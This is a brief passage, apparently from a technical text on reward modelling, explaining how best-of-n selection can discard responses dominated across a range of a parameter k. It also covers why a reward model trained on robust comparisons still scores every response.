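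Training needs a number for every response, so an incomplete ranking is hard to use there. Best-of-$n$ selection can use one by discarding every response that another response beats at all values of $k$ in the range. With $k$ between 0.5 and 2 and equal weights, it would discard C and keep A and B. The developer could then let the starting policy choose between them, or ask a person. Training a new reward model on the comparisons that hold across the range would not leave A and B unranked, because the model would learn that both beat C but would still give each a score.
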